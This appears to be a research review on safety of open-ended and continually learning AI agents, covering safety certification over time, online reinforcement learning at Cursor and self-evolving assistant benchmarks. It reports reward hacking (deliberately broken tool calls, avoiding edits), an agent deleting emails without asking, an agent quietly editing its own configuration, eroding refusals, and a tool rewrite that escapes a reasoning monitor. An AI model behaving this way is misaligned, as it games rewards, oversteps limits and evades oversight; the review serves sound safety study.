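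A policy can succeed at the task it is rewarded for and still be eliminated because another policy does better at that task. Suppose one policy in a corridor is trained to reach square 10 and does so in 90% of episodes, while another is trained to visit both ends and reaches square 10 in 95%. The first policy is then eliminated along with its reward.

Bolouri and colleagues ran the loop in a card game and with three simulated bodies: a cart balancing a pole, a one-legged hopper and a cheetah. The cheetah policies included a backward gallop, a low crawl and repeated vertical jumps, none of which a person had requested. The researchers compared the full method with two simpler versions:

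| Method | Diversity of final policies | Skill at own reward | Win rate on new card tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| No Planner | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| No Planner or parent rewards | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

Diversity measures how much the policies' scores differ across the population's rewards. For the win rates, a controller trained for 10,000 episodes to choose among 15 of the evolved policies, then competed with policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. The win rates are the fairest comparison because each method's diversity score depends on the rewards it generated. However, the win rates come from only three runs of one simple game.

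In one run of the card game, a policy trained on arithmetic patterns did so well under other rewards that it eliminated several specialists. The Planner then requested new kinds of reward, and variety recovered. But surviving policies never train again, so only the population as a whole evolves. Bolouri and colleagues say their environments are too limited to support a claim of unbounded evolution.

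They warn that outside simulations, automatically generated objectives could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in evaluations or reduce human oversight. They recommend restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to stop the system and undo its changes. The experiments did not demonstrate these dangers, but the survival rule makes them plausible because a reward can survive even if nobody wants the behaviour it produces. One advantage is that people can read a reward program much more easily than a goal inside a network.

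### When a safety check expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that developers can't establish the safety of open-ended systems once and for all. An evaluation covers what a system does now, but an open-ended system will later do things that are harder to predict.

They write $M_t$ for what the observer has learned by time $t$ and $h(A)$ for the harm from a product $A$. The estimated risk is the expected harm, given what the observer knows at that time:

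$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t]$$

A product is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

$$R_t(A_u)\le\epsilon<R_t(A_v)\quad\text{for some later times } u<v$$

The observer judges one future product safe, but a later product exceeds the acceptable risk. Sheth and colleagues apply a condition of the same form to alignment.

Suppose a company updates a coding agent every week and accepts a 1% risk that a given week's version deletes a user's files without asking. After tests in week 1, it estimates a risk of 0.4% for the week 2 version and 3% for the week 10 version, which will have learned to use new tools. Certification fails because the week 10 estimate is above the 1% limit, though the tests can still justify releasing the agent in week 2.

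Both estimates use what the company knows in week 1, so the formula describes a danger that the company can already foresee. It would be more worrying if the company also estimated 0.4% for week 10 but the true risk were 3%, which would not be a certification failure under the formula. Covering that case would require comparing the early estimate with a later one, or with the harm that actually occurs.

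Novelty is also not enough to support the argument, because a system could keep inventing surprising card games without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their alignment condition doesn't follow from the definition of open-endedness alone.

According to reports about OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, one agent began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. An agent with a fixed model and no ability to learn could fail in the same way. In a more relevant case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

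### How far the argument holds

Evaluations of ordinary models also become outdated. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) points out that conditions change around deployed agents, most of which have stopped learning, and recommends continued learning as the remedy. The CoinRun agent failed when the coin moved, although its network had not changed. But developers can rerun a fixed agent, reproduce its failure and add the case to their tests, whereas if an agent keeps changing, they ran last week's tests on a different policy.

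Sheth and colleagues recommend repeated evaluation. The definition of open-endedness gives this some support, because learnability means that an observer who keeps watching makes better predictions. But those predictions may still not be good enough, and the tests may not keep up with the agent. If an agent changes every five hours and a safety test takes a day, the agent will be four versions ahead when the result arrives, unless the developers delay its release.

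A series of good results can also mislead. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), one version of a driving planner showed no detectable change in its driving score over six updates, with an uncertain total decline of 0.038. The seventh update lowered the score by 0.468. The planner had lost skill rather than acquired a new goal, but a developer who had relaxed the tests after the sixth update would have missed the loss.

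Variety might reduce the need for such checks by removing brittle shortcuts. XLand's success on unfamiliar games supports this, as does the finding that moving the coin or cheese in some training levels corrected the agent's goal. However, variety may also favour reward-seeking or another general drive if it transfers between tasks better than local skills. In a small example of a general strategy winning, the arithmetic policy in *Habitats* eliminated specialists, though it involved no reward-seeking.

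### Agents that learn after deployment

Developers have good reason to let deployed agents keep learning. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), some agents stored lessons from feedback without changing their networks. With one model, they succeeded 2.6 times as often as agents that discarded the feedback, and with another, 1.6 times as often. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes building such lessons into the model, then redeploying the model to collect more.

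The coding company Cursor already trains its Composer model with online reinforcement learning. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

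The process also produced two reward hacks. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time, honest attempts average −0.6, while a broken call receives no penalty. Training lowers the probability of honest attempts, which raises the probability of broken calls. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

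Cursor began counting broken calls as failures, and it changed the reward for editing after monitoring revealed the drop in edits. Jackson and colleagues compare each attempted hack to a bug report, but a hack is useful in that way only if somebody notices it. Users might notice missing edits sooner than a subtle security flaw.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured changes in safety directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They trained two models on coding tasks that the models invented for themselves, and tested them every ten steps for 200 steps. The share of safe responses to harmful requests gradually fell. One of the two was a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, so it had less safety training to lose.

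In another of their tests, a coding agent collected strategies from past work while its network stayed the same. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when the prompt included those strategies. Some of this drop might come from having any extra coding advice in the prompt, rather than from what the agent had learned. The researchers also gave models records of which actions had pleased customers. One model then told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked before. Its reliance on reassurance is a context-bound heuristic that formed without any change to the network, although the researchers wrote the records.

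*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated personal assistants that updated themselves with matched assistants that did not. After feedback on everyday tasks, the self-updating assistants could revise their operating instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switched off the updates and gave both groups new tasks. The updated assistants completed 47.2% of them, compared with 35.7% for the others. However, the updated assistants behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the others never did.

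That contrast is exaggerated because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged assistant would pass and the updated one would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, the updated assistants failed 32% and the unchanged ones 24%. This comparison is better evidence that updating caused some of the failures, but the tests still came from a search for failures, so the rates don't measure how common failures would be in ordinary use.

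Predictions of long-term drift have much weaker support. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a simulation in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. It advises treating that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The simulation models drift as a random process, so it can't establish that real agents drift this way. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes drift as possible when developers select updates without checking the relevant safety constraints, but does not assume that usefulness and safety conflict.

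In the demonstrated changes, agents mostly become less cautious, exploit rewards or apply local rules too widely. These changes don't show agents forming long-term goals of their own, but ordinary capability tests could still miss them. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) uses seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following to check whether learning during deployment harms general abilities, but an agent could do well on all seven and still have stopped refusing harmful requests.

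Das and colleagues also tried a monitor that reads an assistant's written reasoning before the assistant acts. In tests on one model, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. One assistant had rewritten a tool so that it removed sensitive details only on request. An assistant can use such a tool without writing anything suspicious, because the fault is in the tool's code.
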